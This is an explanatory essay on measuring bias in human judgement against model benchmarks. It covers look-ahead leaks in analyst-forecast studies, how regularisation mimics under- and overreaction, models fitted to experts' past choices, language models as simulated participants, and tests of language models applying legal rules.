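*Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) attributes the profit to information that nobody had at the time. Removing this look-ahead bias eliminated the alpha, and other machine-learning models and combinations of them did not bring it back. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, forecast earnings just as accurately and made better trading profits. *Expectations Matter* (Campbell, Ham, Lu and Wood, 2026), a later comparison of analysts with machine forecasts, lists in its references a corrigendum that van Binsbergen and colleagues posted in January 2025.

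The original paper had explicitly ruled out such a leak. It also criticised earlier linear models on similar grounds, because their designers had picked variables already known to have predicted earnings well. So later information can easily get into a forecast even when researchers take care to keep it out.

Each training example pairs the information available on one date with earnings that the firm announced later. A model that forecasts earnings a year ahead in January 2010 can therefore only use examples from about January 2009 or earlier, because the results for later ones haven't come out yet. If a researcher trains it on examples from all of 2009, matched with the earnings that firms announced during 2010, the model will contain information about how 2010 turned out.

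Dates in a database can cause the same trouble. A firm whose quarter ends on 31 March may not report until late April. If the database files the result under March, a model run on 5 April will use a number that no outside analyst could have had. Government statistics are another risk because agencies revise them for years, so Van Binsbergen and colleagues used the figures as first published.

A leak is especially damaging to a benchmark because it makes good forecasters look biased. Suppose an analyst forecasts $2.00 for each of two firms, and nobody could have done better with the information available. One firm then earns $2.40 and the other $1.60. A model with half of this later news built in would have forecast $2.20 and $1.80. Compared with the model, the analyst appears 20 cents too pessimistic about the first firm and 20 cents too optimistic about the second. A simulated trade that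 buys the first and bets against the second will show a profit, since share prices rise on good news and fall on bad. But no one could have used the model's forecasts to make that trade at the time, because they depend on news that came later.

The leak in this example leaves the model's average error at zero, so checking the average would not have revealed it. The trading test would have wrongly seemed to confirm the benchmark. When Van Binsbergen and colleagues replaced the model's forecast with actual future earnings, the simulated returns became many times larger, which shows how much a leak can inflate them.

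A leak of later information doesn't always overturn a result, but the only way to find out is to rerun the analysis without that information. Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues (2021) did this for their own study of bond returns in *Corrigendum*, and found that their models still predicted returns, though less well.

### What survives

The finding that analysts are too optimistic on average still holds, because measuring their optimism takes only their forecasts and the announced earnings. Other researchers have found it without a model. *Experts' earning forecasts* (2004) reports that analysts were too optimistic on average and became less so as the announcement approached, although the bias nearly vanished around 1994 and 2003. It mentions that analysts' employers benefit from rising markets, so some of the optimism may come from incentives rather than faulty reasoning.

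*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) confirms the optimism in about 460,000 forecasts by 2,810 analysts of US firms between 2012 and 2019. When the researchers shuffled the errors among analysts who had forecast the same firm at the same horizon in the same year, the results looked much like the real ones. This suggests that analysts largely share the bias, so comparing one analyst with the others would not reveal it.

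*Expectations Matter* reports that 80% of the machine forecasts tested failed to beat analysts, but the most accurate one beat them consistently. It did so by correcting predictable errors related to analysts' past mistakes, the level of earnings they forecast and the firm's share price. An earlier version of the study, in Ham's *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning* (2024), covers 3,024 models and finds that the best one's advantage was large enough to matter only for small firms and longer horizons.

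Neither the alpha of 1.54% nor the forest's claimed superiority over linear models holds up. Some mispricing may remain, since *Expectations Matter* finds that share prices correct for most but not all of the analysts' predictable bias, with delays of up to nine months. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also concluded that managers issue more shares when analysts are too optimistic about their firm. That may well be true, but the evidence relies on the same firm-by-firm measure of bias, so the conclusion needs to be retested with a clean benchmark.

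### Why a sensible forecaster can fail a test for bias

Economists also have a test for bias that doesn't compare the forecaster with a model. It asks whether a forecaster's revisions predict the errors that follow:

error = a + γ × revision + chance,

where the error is actual earnings minus the forecast. If γ is positive, earnings tend to come in above the forecast after an upward revision, so the forecaster should have revised further. Economists call this underreaction. If γ is negative, the forecaster revised too far, which they call overreaction. They usually attribute either result to psychology, such as anchoring on an earlier view.

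Frank, Gao and Yang argue in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023, revised November 2025) that good statistical practice can produce the same results. Their explanation is regularisation, the practice of deliberately shrinking a model's estimates, usually towards zero, so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in its training data. Ridge regression, for instance, penalises large coefficients. Limiting the depth of a random forest's trees serves a similar purpose.

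Suppose a forecaster uses one signal, such as new orders, and each extra point on it actually adds $1 to earnings. The forecaster has to estimate this effect from a short record, and a standard unbiased estimate is equally likely to be $0 or $2. Either estimate is wrong by $1, so the average squared error is 1. Halving every estimate gives $0 or $1, which reduces the average squared error to 0.5 because the estimate is now exactly right half the time.

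Halving is therefore the better policy, but it lowers the average estimate to 50 cents. When the signal rises by a point, the forecast rises by 50 cents on average, while earnings rise by $1. Upward revisions are then followed by earnings that beat the forecast, which the test counts as underreaction. An economist with decades of data can see the pattern, but the forecaster had only the short record and was right to be cautious.

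Noise pushes the other way. If the signal jumps for no good reason, the forecaster raises the forecast and earnings don't follow, which looks like overreaction. Frank and colleagues derive the combined effect. In the simple case where noise doesn't carry over from one year to the next, their formula becomes

γ = [(1 − ρ²)λ − ρ²n] / [(1 − ρ²)s + (1 + ρ²)n],

where s is the variance of the firm's true earning power, n is the variance of the noise, ρ is how much of this year's earning power carries over to the next and λ is the strength of the shrinkage. With s = n = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a forecaster who doesn't shrink at all gets γ = −0.125, apparent overreaction. At λ = 1 the result is +0.25, apparent underreaction.

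The part of this argument about noise is less convincing than the part about shrinkage. The forecaster in the model uses only the latest signal. Without shrinkage, if the forecaster also made the best use of all the earlier signals, no revision could predict their errors. So the apparent overreaction partly reflects the forecaster's failure to use earlier signals, which is arguably a real mistake.

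### Results at one and two years

Frank and colleagues applied the test to analysts and to three kinds of model, using US data from 1986 to 2019. They fitted each model only to data from before the forecast.

| Forecaster | γ, one year | Squared error, one year | γ, two years | Squared error, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.114 | 0.959 | −0.003 | 1.988 |
| Ridge regression | 0.006 | 0.918 | −0.606 | 4.011 |
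| Gradient boosting | 0.058 | 0.901 | −0.233 | 2.088 |
| Random forest | 0.044 | 0.892 | −0.237 | 2.076 |

In one-year forecasts, analysts underreact and the models underreact much less. In two-year forecasts, analysts pass the test and all three models overreact heavily. A program has no emotions or wishful thinking, so failing this test can't be proof of either.

But the two-year results are not good evidence about rational forecasters, because all three models were less accurate than the analysts at that horizon, and ridge regression had about twice the analysts' squared error. The models also received the analysts' average forecast as an input, so some of the models' underreaction at one year could come from that forecast. The analysts' one-year coefficient is about twice that of the nearest model, so the analysts may also have a human bias, in addition to any statistical effect.

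Frank and colleagues tested this more directly by strengthening the regularisation in their models, and γ rose, as the formula predicts. They also looked up the education of 858 analysts. Before 2013, the 173 with technical training had coefficients near zero, and the others underreacted. After 2013, once free software had made regularised methods easy to use, the technical group shifted sharply towards overreaction, while the others changed only a little. This fits the theory, but the researchers didn't observe who used the software. They also included only analysts who were still forecasting in 2018, so the data for earlier years leave out everyone who had quit by then.

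### Choices in the benchmark that look like human bias

Regularisation can also mislead someone who uses the model itself as the benchmark. Suppose the average firm earns $1 a share, and the best forecasts for two unusual firms are a profit of $3 and a loss of $1. A model that shrinks differences from the average by a fifth will forecast a profit of $2.60 and a loss of 60 cents. Compared with the model, an analyst who gives the best forecast for both firms will look 40 cents too optimistic about the strong one and 40 cents too pessimistic about the weak one. A psychologist might wrongly conclude that the analyst exaggerates differences between firms, because the model understates them.

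A model's forecasts can also be biased in the same direction as people's. In Frank and colleagues' study, analysts' one-year forecasts were 21 cents too high on average over the whole period, and the random forest's were 10 cents too high. (Frank and colleagues call these forecasts pessimistic, but earnings came in below them.) Measured against this forest, analysts would seem only 11 cents too optimistic, which understates their bias by almost half. The ridge model's forecasts were 17 cents too high, so using it as the benchmark would understate the bias by about four-fifths. Van Binsbergen and colleagues reported an average error of under 3 cents for their own one-year random forest. The analysts' measured bias therefore depends a good deal on who built the benchmark and how.

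A gap between analyst and model may also reflect something the analyst knows. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built an AI analyst that predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. The humans still did better when institutional knowledge was crucial, as with firms that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets.

Earnings data offer a way to settle such disputes, which bail data mostly don't. A researcher can take all the cases in which analysts were well above the model and check whether the analysts or the model came closer to the announced earnings. If the analysts did, the benchmark is at fault. The check works only if the researcher fixes the model beforehand, because choosing the best of 3,000 models after seeing the results also uses later information. In *Expectations Matter*, the best design choices stayed stable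 over time, which is somewhat reassuring on this point.

### Language models and past events

Later information can leak into a language model's forecast even if the researcher makes no mistake. A model asked to forecast a firm's 2022 earnings from a 2021 report may have been trained on text that includes the 2022 results, and telling it to ignore them doesn't remove what it learned from them.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model's forecasts draw on memory of what happened. The researchers gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, a date without the news and recorded how much probability it assigned to "up" or "down" instead of to not knowing. They then checked whether its forecasts from news headlines were better where this apparent recall was stronger. *Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides on the work, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase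 in recall made the link between the model's signal and the next day's return about 32% stronger. For events after the training data ended, recall made no significant difference, though the model's signal could still predict outcomes.

The leak can occur even when nobody asks for a forecast. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the business sentiment in transcripts of calls between large US companies and investors. In one version, they told the model that the ratings would later help to predict stock returns. This made the ratings better predictors of returns before October 2023, when the model's training data ended, but not afterwards.

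Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem with more recent years. The safest test uses only events that happened after the training data ended. This leaves few outcomes to check, especially for forecasts two years ahead, and the model will probably be out of date by the time there are enough.

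## Models of typical human choices as a reference point

No later outcome can show whether a criminal sentence, an essay mark or an opening offer in a negotiation was right, but there are usually plenty of past human decisions in such cases. A model trained on these decisions can provide a descriptive benchmark of what people typically choose. The head of a court can use it to notice that one judge gives burglars twice the usual sentence and ask why, even if the usual sentence is wrong.

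A model of typical human choices can be more accurate than the people it learned from, as the "predicted judge" was in the New York bail study.

### How a copy can beat the original

Suppose the correct sentence for a certain kind of burglary is 24 months. Half the judges give 22 months and half give 34, so the average is 28. The judges' shared bias is 4 months, and their individual sentences scatter around the average by 6. Their errors are −2 and +10, whose squares are 4 and 100, so the mean squared error is 52. This figure always splits into two parts:

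mean squared error = bias² + noise² = 4² + 6² = 16 + 36 = 52,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements.

A model that predicts the average sentence gives 28 months every time. Its squared error is 16, less than a third of the judges' 52, although it has no information about the correct sentence. The whole gain comes from removing the scatter, and the 4 months of shared bias remain.

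The gain also depends on using the model's average prediction. A language model that has learned the full spread of sentences and draws one answer at random will give 22 months half the time and 34 months the other half, so it is as inaccurate as the judges. Its user has to ask it the same question many times and average the answers.

### Models fitted to one expert

Psychologists noticed this effect long before language models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists who had judged, from only 11 personality questionnaire scores per patient, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a linear model of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 86% of the models agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were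 fitted to. When he fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

The improvement was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, rose from 0.28 to 0.31. Goldberg explains it with an equation for the psychologist's accuracy r:

r = G·R·S + C·√(1 − R²)·√(1 − S²).

R is how well the best possible linear rule predicts the diagnosis, G is how closely the psychologist's own linear rule resembles that best rule, and S is how closely the psychologist follows their own rule. C measures whether the psychologist's departures from their own rule contain any insight. Replacing the psychologist with the model sets S to 1, which leaves G·R. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Departing from the rule therefore lowered accuracy by about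 0.07, and the insight in those departures raised it by about 0.05.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. This average reached 0.35, and a model fitted to it reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model removed little more and lost some of the psychologists' insight.

The errors that remained were much larger than the ones the models removed. A simple formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44, so the psychologists lost far more accuracy through their choice of weights than through inconsistency. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a simulation of them will reproduce it. Correlation also can't detect a constant bias. A psychologist who rated every patient two steps too psychotic would have scored the same, so these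 studies don't test for anything like the judges' extra 4 months.

A model of one person also reproduces that person's peculiarities, such as unusual harshness. Only a model of many people averages out such differences.

### Random weights do about as well

If a model outperforms the expert it copies, that does not necessarily mean it has captured the expert's wisdom. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing such models with linear models whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random. They chose only the direction of each weight sensibly, so that better grades, for example, counted in a student's favour. The table gives the average correlation with the truth in five studies.

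| Task | Experts or judges | Models of them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

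The models beat the people in every study, but models with random weights did about as well, and models with equal weights did better than both. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. When an expert disagrees with a model of their own past judgements, the model is more likely to be right, mostly because it is consistent and only slightly because of its particular weights.

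Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, while models of them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios that the models used, and 72% of the models were more accurate than their loan officers. So whether a person or their model is more accurate can depend on a fairly technical choice in how the model is built.

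### When biased decisions can teach a better rule

Noise is a nuisance here, but it can also help a model escape a bias. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, shows how with a theoretical model of hiring. Suppose a recruiter can interview only one of two applicants, one from a famous university and the other from an obscure one. For this job, 60% of applicants from obscure universities would pass the interview, compared with 30% of those from famous ones. The recruiter is biased towards famous universities but sometimes picks the other applicant for an irrelevant reason, such as the weather.

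The firm records only whether each applicant passed an interview, and counts applicants it never interviewed as not having passed. If the recruiter picks the applicant from the obscure university with probability q, a model fitted to these records learns a success rate of 0.6q for obscure universities and 0.3(1 − q) for famous ones. The model then always picks the applicant from the type of university with the higher rate.

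| Recruiter picks obscure university | Recorded success, obscure | Recorded success, famous | Model always picks | Recruiter's pass rate | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Famous | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | Famous | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Obscure | 42% | 60% |

With no noise, the model reproduces the bias exactly. With a little noise, it does worse than the recruiter because it leaves out the recruiter's occasional lucky picks. Once q, the share of the time the recruiter picks the better applicant, passes one third, the model reverses the bias. In general, q has to exceed p₀/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ is the pass rate of the better type and p₀ that of the worse one. If the rates were 90% and 10%, the recruiter would need to pick the better applicant just over a tenth of the time. A little noise is enough to correct the most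 harmful biases, but correcting small ones takes a lot. Even a model that picks the right type will underestimate that type's advantage unless the recruiter chose completely at random.

This doesn't help a model fitted to choices alone. In the last row, such a model would learn that the recruiter prefers famous universities 60% of the time, and would keep recommending them. The interview results provide the correction, and noise only ensures that there are some to learn from. The noise also has to be random. If the recruiter makes exceptions only for applicants who are obviously brilliant, those applicants' results will make the whole group look better than it is, which is the selective labels problem again.

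Cowgill's condition arises partly from the poor records. A firm that also recorded who got an interview could compare pass rates among those interviewed. Given enough cases, it would find rates of 60% and 30%, however rarely the recruiter made an exception. But many firms do have poor records, and Cowgill concludes that experts' decisions may be worse training data than novices' if the experts are more consistent but share a bias.

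In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm trained to predict who would pass the company's interviews overrode human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass an interview and get an offer than candidates picked by both, and the interviewers didn't know who had picked whom. The effects were strongest among candidates whom recruiters had rarely selected but had treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts. Passing an interview is itself a human judgement, so the algorithm could have learned the interviewers' biases. This is less of a worry because the people it selected were also more productive once hired, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

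### Centaur

Each of the models so far covers one task. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to build a single model that predicts human choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The tasks include choosing between gambles, remembering lists and finding out which of several slot machines pays best. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text, listing every participant's choices in order.

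They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on this text. They left its existing parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The training loss counted only the words that recorded a human choice, so the model learned to predict what people did and not how experimenters write instructions.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had held back from its training. Its average log loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models of the individual tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better on a version of a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and on a slot-machine task with three options,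 although the closest tasks in its training had two.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back into it. In one task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, others plan ahead, and many do some of both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range. This is useful in a descriptive benchmark, which should show how much people vary as well as what they do on average.

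In the main test, Centaur's input included each participant's earlier choices, so a departure from its prediction shows that the person has changed their behaviour. If someone has ignored base rates for fifty rounds, Centaur will predict that they do so in the fifty-first, and even a consistently odd person's choices will differ little from its predictions. To compare someone with people in general, a user would have to leave out that person's history, and the headline figures don't measure how well Centaur predicts without it. Maia, a model trained on human chess games, raises fewer such questions because it covers only chess.

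### Prediction without explanation

Centaur attracted a lot of criticism from psychologists. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the Psych-101 data but dispute that the model contributes to a theory of the mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can. This is a serious fault in a benchmark, because people with normal memories would look forgetful by comparison.

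Centaur may also predict answers without using the task at all. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, researchers at Zhejiang University argue that it probably overfitted, learning patterns in the answers but not what the tasks required. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint, raises a similar suspicion. If they are right, Centaur may be accurate on experiments like those in its data but a poor guide to what people would do if the question changed.

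*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that Centaur's success doesn't reveal why people behave as they do. A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, but Centaur would probably learn that pattern as readily as the real one if it were in the data. The paper also points out that Centaur reads a text version of each experiment, while the human participants often saw pictures or had to respond quickly. Nobody has given the text versions to people, so the format could explain part of any difference between a person and Centaur.

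In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to match Centaur's predictions using language models that had no special training on human choices, only a description of how the task was structured. On a standard learning task, some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and the differences were not always statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against the "ascription fallacy" of inferring that a system works like a human mind because its output is human-like.

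Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. A model can predict a cautious choice between gambles without showing whether loss aversion, inattention or noise caused it.

These critics are right that Centaur is not a theory of the mind, but a descriptive benchmark doesn't have to be one. A table of average heights can show that someone is unusually tall without explaining growth. The lack of a mechanism matters in new situations, where there is no data on what is typical and the user has to trust the model's extrapolation. It also matters when someone wants to know why a judge departed from the typical choice, because the size of the departure doesn't explain it.

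### Simulated participants

Many researchers skip the special training and ask a general language model to answer as a person of a certain age, sex and background would. If this worked, anyone could get a descriptive benchmark for any question in minutes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, February 2026) reviews the evidence on how well this works.

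Language models are quite good at reproducing the direction of effects found in people. In the largest comparison in the review, which covered 156 published experiments, they reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, their responses also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human participants had shown none. A model that produces effects this often will reproduce most of the real ones, so a high replication rate is not enough to show that it matches human judgement.

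The simulated effects also tend to be too large, and the answers vary too little. Reduced variation is especially misleading when judging an individual. Suppose judges' sentences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 months, and a simulation gets the average right but has a standard deviation of only 3 months. About one real judge in four departs from the average by 7 months or more, but only one in fifty simulated judges would, so an ordinary judge would look extreme by comparison with the simulation.

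Two studies from 2026 suggest that much depends on the model and the question. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments as a test called HumanStudy-Bench and gave it to 10 language models, many of them small or cheap. They used only findings that later human studies supported. The estimated probability that the simulated and human results agree on whether an effect exists and in which direction ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. No model scored above 0.29 on a second measure, which compares the sizes of effects. On that measure, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated numbers would show.

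Describing the simulated person in more detail did not reliably help. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a full backstory for each participant, its agreement score rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on individual thinking but fell from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games. Tuning the description on one set of questions could easily make the benchmark worse on another.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a better match in a single experiment. In the human version, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, and some of them also saw a credibility label from an AI system. The label had a tiny effect, explaining about 0.3% of the variation in ratings after allowing for the other factors. The figure was 0.2% when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replaced the people, but 16.8%, more than fifty times too large, when a small Llama model did.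 All the models got the direction of the effect right. Models therefore don't always exaggerate effects, but one experiment with one good model is weak evidence, and GPT-5.2 still missed most of the small difference in how political groups responded to the label.

### What a simulation has to prove

Matching human results in a few experiments doesn't justify using a model to simulate people in the next one. Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for treating a model's answers as interchangeable with human ones, one of which is that the model must not have seen the questions during training. Otherwise, it could reproduce published results. The review cites a survey of 53 comparisons between language models and people, only one of which used new scenarios.

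The other condition, which is harder to meet, is that the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare. Suppose rich and poor people give the same amount to a charity on average, but the model predicts $1 too much for the rich and $1 too little for the poor. If the groups are equally large, the average error is zero, yet the simulation shows a $2 gap that doesn't exist. High accuracy doesn't prevent this. The review describes a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues note that a researcher who could be sure of meeting this condition would no longer need the simulation.

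One recommendation is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the model. In the simplest version, a researcher has the model predict judges' sentences in 10,000 cases, and the predictions average 30 months. Real judges then pass sentence in a random 200 of those cases, and their sentences average 2 months less than the model's predictions for the same cases, so the corrected estimate of the typical sentence is 28 months. This corrects for the model's bias in the average, and the estimate can be more precise than one based on the 200 human answers alone. The correction makes the benchmark an accurate description of what judges do, but if judges are 4 months too harsh, the benchmark will be too.

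Wang cites work, first published in 2024, suggesting that language models overestimate how rational people are. Hullman and colleagues likewise report that models often follow economic theory more closely than people do in decision tasks. More recent evidence is indirect. For example, Shapira and colleagues found that tuning makes models worse at predicting people in repeated games. In HumanStudy-Bench, five of the ten models never scored above 0.32 on strategic games, in which people often don't follow game theory. These low scores are consistent with the earlier findings, but they don't show that the models erred by being too rational.

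Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average, 70% of people take the sure coins but the model predicts that only 40% will. Someone who takes them is in the majority but would appear to be in the minority when judged against the model. If taking the sure coins is a mistake, comparing them with the model reveals a shared bias that an accurate description of people would have missed. But this happens only because the model's prediction is wrong, and a user who trusts that prediction will blame the individual instead of recognising that most people make the same mistake.

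### What a departure from the typical shows

In the burglary example, one judge gives 22 months and another gives 34. Both differ from the model's 28 months by 6, so comparing them with the model can't show that the first judge is much closer to the correct sentence.

A big enough departure is more informative. If the shared bias is b and a judge departs from the typical sentence by e, the judge's error is b + e. If e is more than twice the size of b, in either direction, the judge is further from the correct sentence than the model. So if a court had good reason to think its judges' shared bias was at most 4 months, it could treat a departure of more than 8 months as a likely mistake. But past sentences alone can't establish that limit, and the reasoning assumes the judge knew nothing relevant beyond what was in the file.

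With yes-or-no decisions, a single departure from the most common choice means very little. If a model correctly estimates that 30% of judges would release a certain kind of defendant, a judge who releases one is in a minority but hardly strange. Over 100 such defendants, a typical judge would release about 30. A judge who releases 60 clearly follows a different policy from colleagues, and the court can reasonably ask about it, though that policy may be better than theirs.

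Inconsistency is stronger evidence of error. If a judge gives 22 months in one case and 34 in a later case that is the same in every relevant respect, at least one sentence must be wrong by 6 months or more, because they are 12 months apart. The same holds when two judges disagree about equivalent cases. A model trained on human choices helps to find such pairs by showing which cases people usually treat alike. It can't show which sentence is wrong, and using it to choose the one nearer the average would favour whichever sentence better fits the judges' shared bias.

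## Language models as consistent appliers of legal rules

When two judges disagree about equivalent cases, a model of the sentences judges usually give can't show which of them is wrong. A language model might be able to, because its training text includes statutes, textbooks and appeal rulings that explain what a rule requires, as well as cases in which judges applied it badly. People often break rules they know, but a model that has learned a rule won't necessarily break it in the same cases.

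Judges' written opinions may also be better training material than their conduct. A judge who is lenient because a defendant is likeable doesn't write that down, but cites a statute and a precedent. The opinions therefore contain mostly legal reasons and little about such lapses. A language model trained on them could absorb less of the judges' shared bias than a model trained on the sentences they impose, at least where judges don't admit to the bias. Opinions also record who won, so the model could still learn some of the bias from the outcomes.

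Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested how consistently language models apply legal rules by giving them two exercises that other researchers had given to US federal judges.

### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The defendant was a military leader who had sent supplies to forces that committed atrocities. The judges had to decide whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Some received a precedent rejecting that requirement, which supports the conviction, and the rest received one adopting it, which supports reversal. The experiment also varied whether the defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or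 was unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal. This difference should have little bearing on the legal question. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same exercise to 91 law students.

Posner and Saran had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, decide each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows roughly how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
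|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions but no significant effect on those of GPT-4o or the students. The precedent shifted the model's and the students' decisions in the direction it supported. It shifted the judges' decisions in the opposite direction, although this may be chance because there were only 31 judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a model trained on such reasons would have had little opportunity to learn how sympathy affects decisions.

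GPT-4o still upheld three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so the model was free to uphold them. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans towards upholding decisions because appeal courts usually do, which would mean it inherited one human bias even though it ignored another. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges, it gave 17 or 18 votes for upholding in every version.

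Posner and Saran also told the model that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, but the defendant's character still had no significant effect on its decisions. The defendant's character did affect its answers when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. A model whose even-handedness depends on the role named in the prompt needs careful testing before anyone relies on it as a benchmark.

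In 12 of 14 further runs with various models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's newer models at the time, followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect. But sympathy made a difference in four of the 14 runs, and in one of these the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle cues because they had to summarise some of the documents to fit its input limit. This seems doubtful, because the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

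*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found similarly mixed results. The models tested showed a weaker halo effect than people, meaning that one good quality had less influence on the rest of their assessment. But they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to regard someone as more moral because they have been wronged.

### A choice between two states' laws

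Critics objected that a war crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's normal work. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) therefore repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges on a more ordinary case. In that case, a woman is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

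Klerman and Spamann created eight versions of the case by varying three things: the court's location, the accident's location, and whether the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states, and both people lived in the other.

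GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and chose the expected law in all 200 runs. The judges chose it 52% of the time.

| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Expected law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
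| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. GPT-5 might have seen the original study in training, but it couldn't identify the source of the materials when Posner and Saran asked.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, likewise places GPT-4o well behind the GPT-5 series in legal reasoning, so the weaker results of older models are probably weak evidence of how current ones perform.

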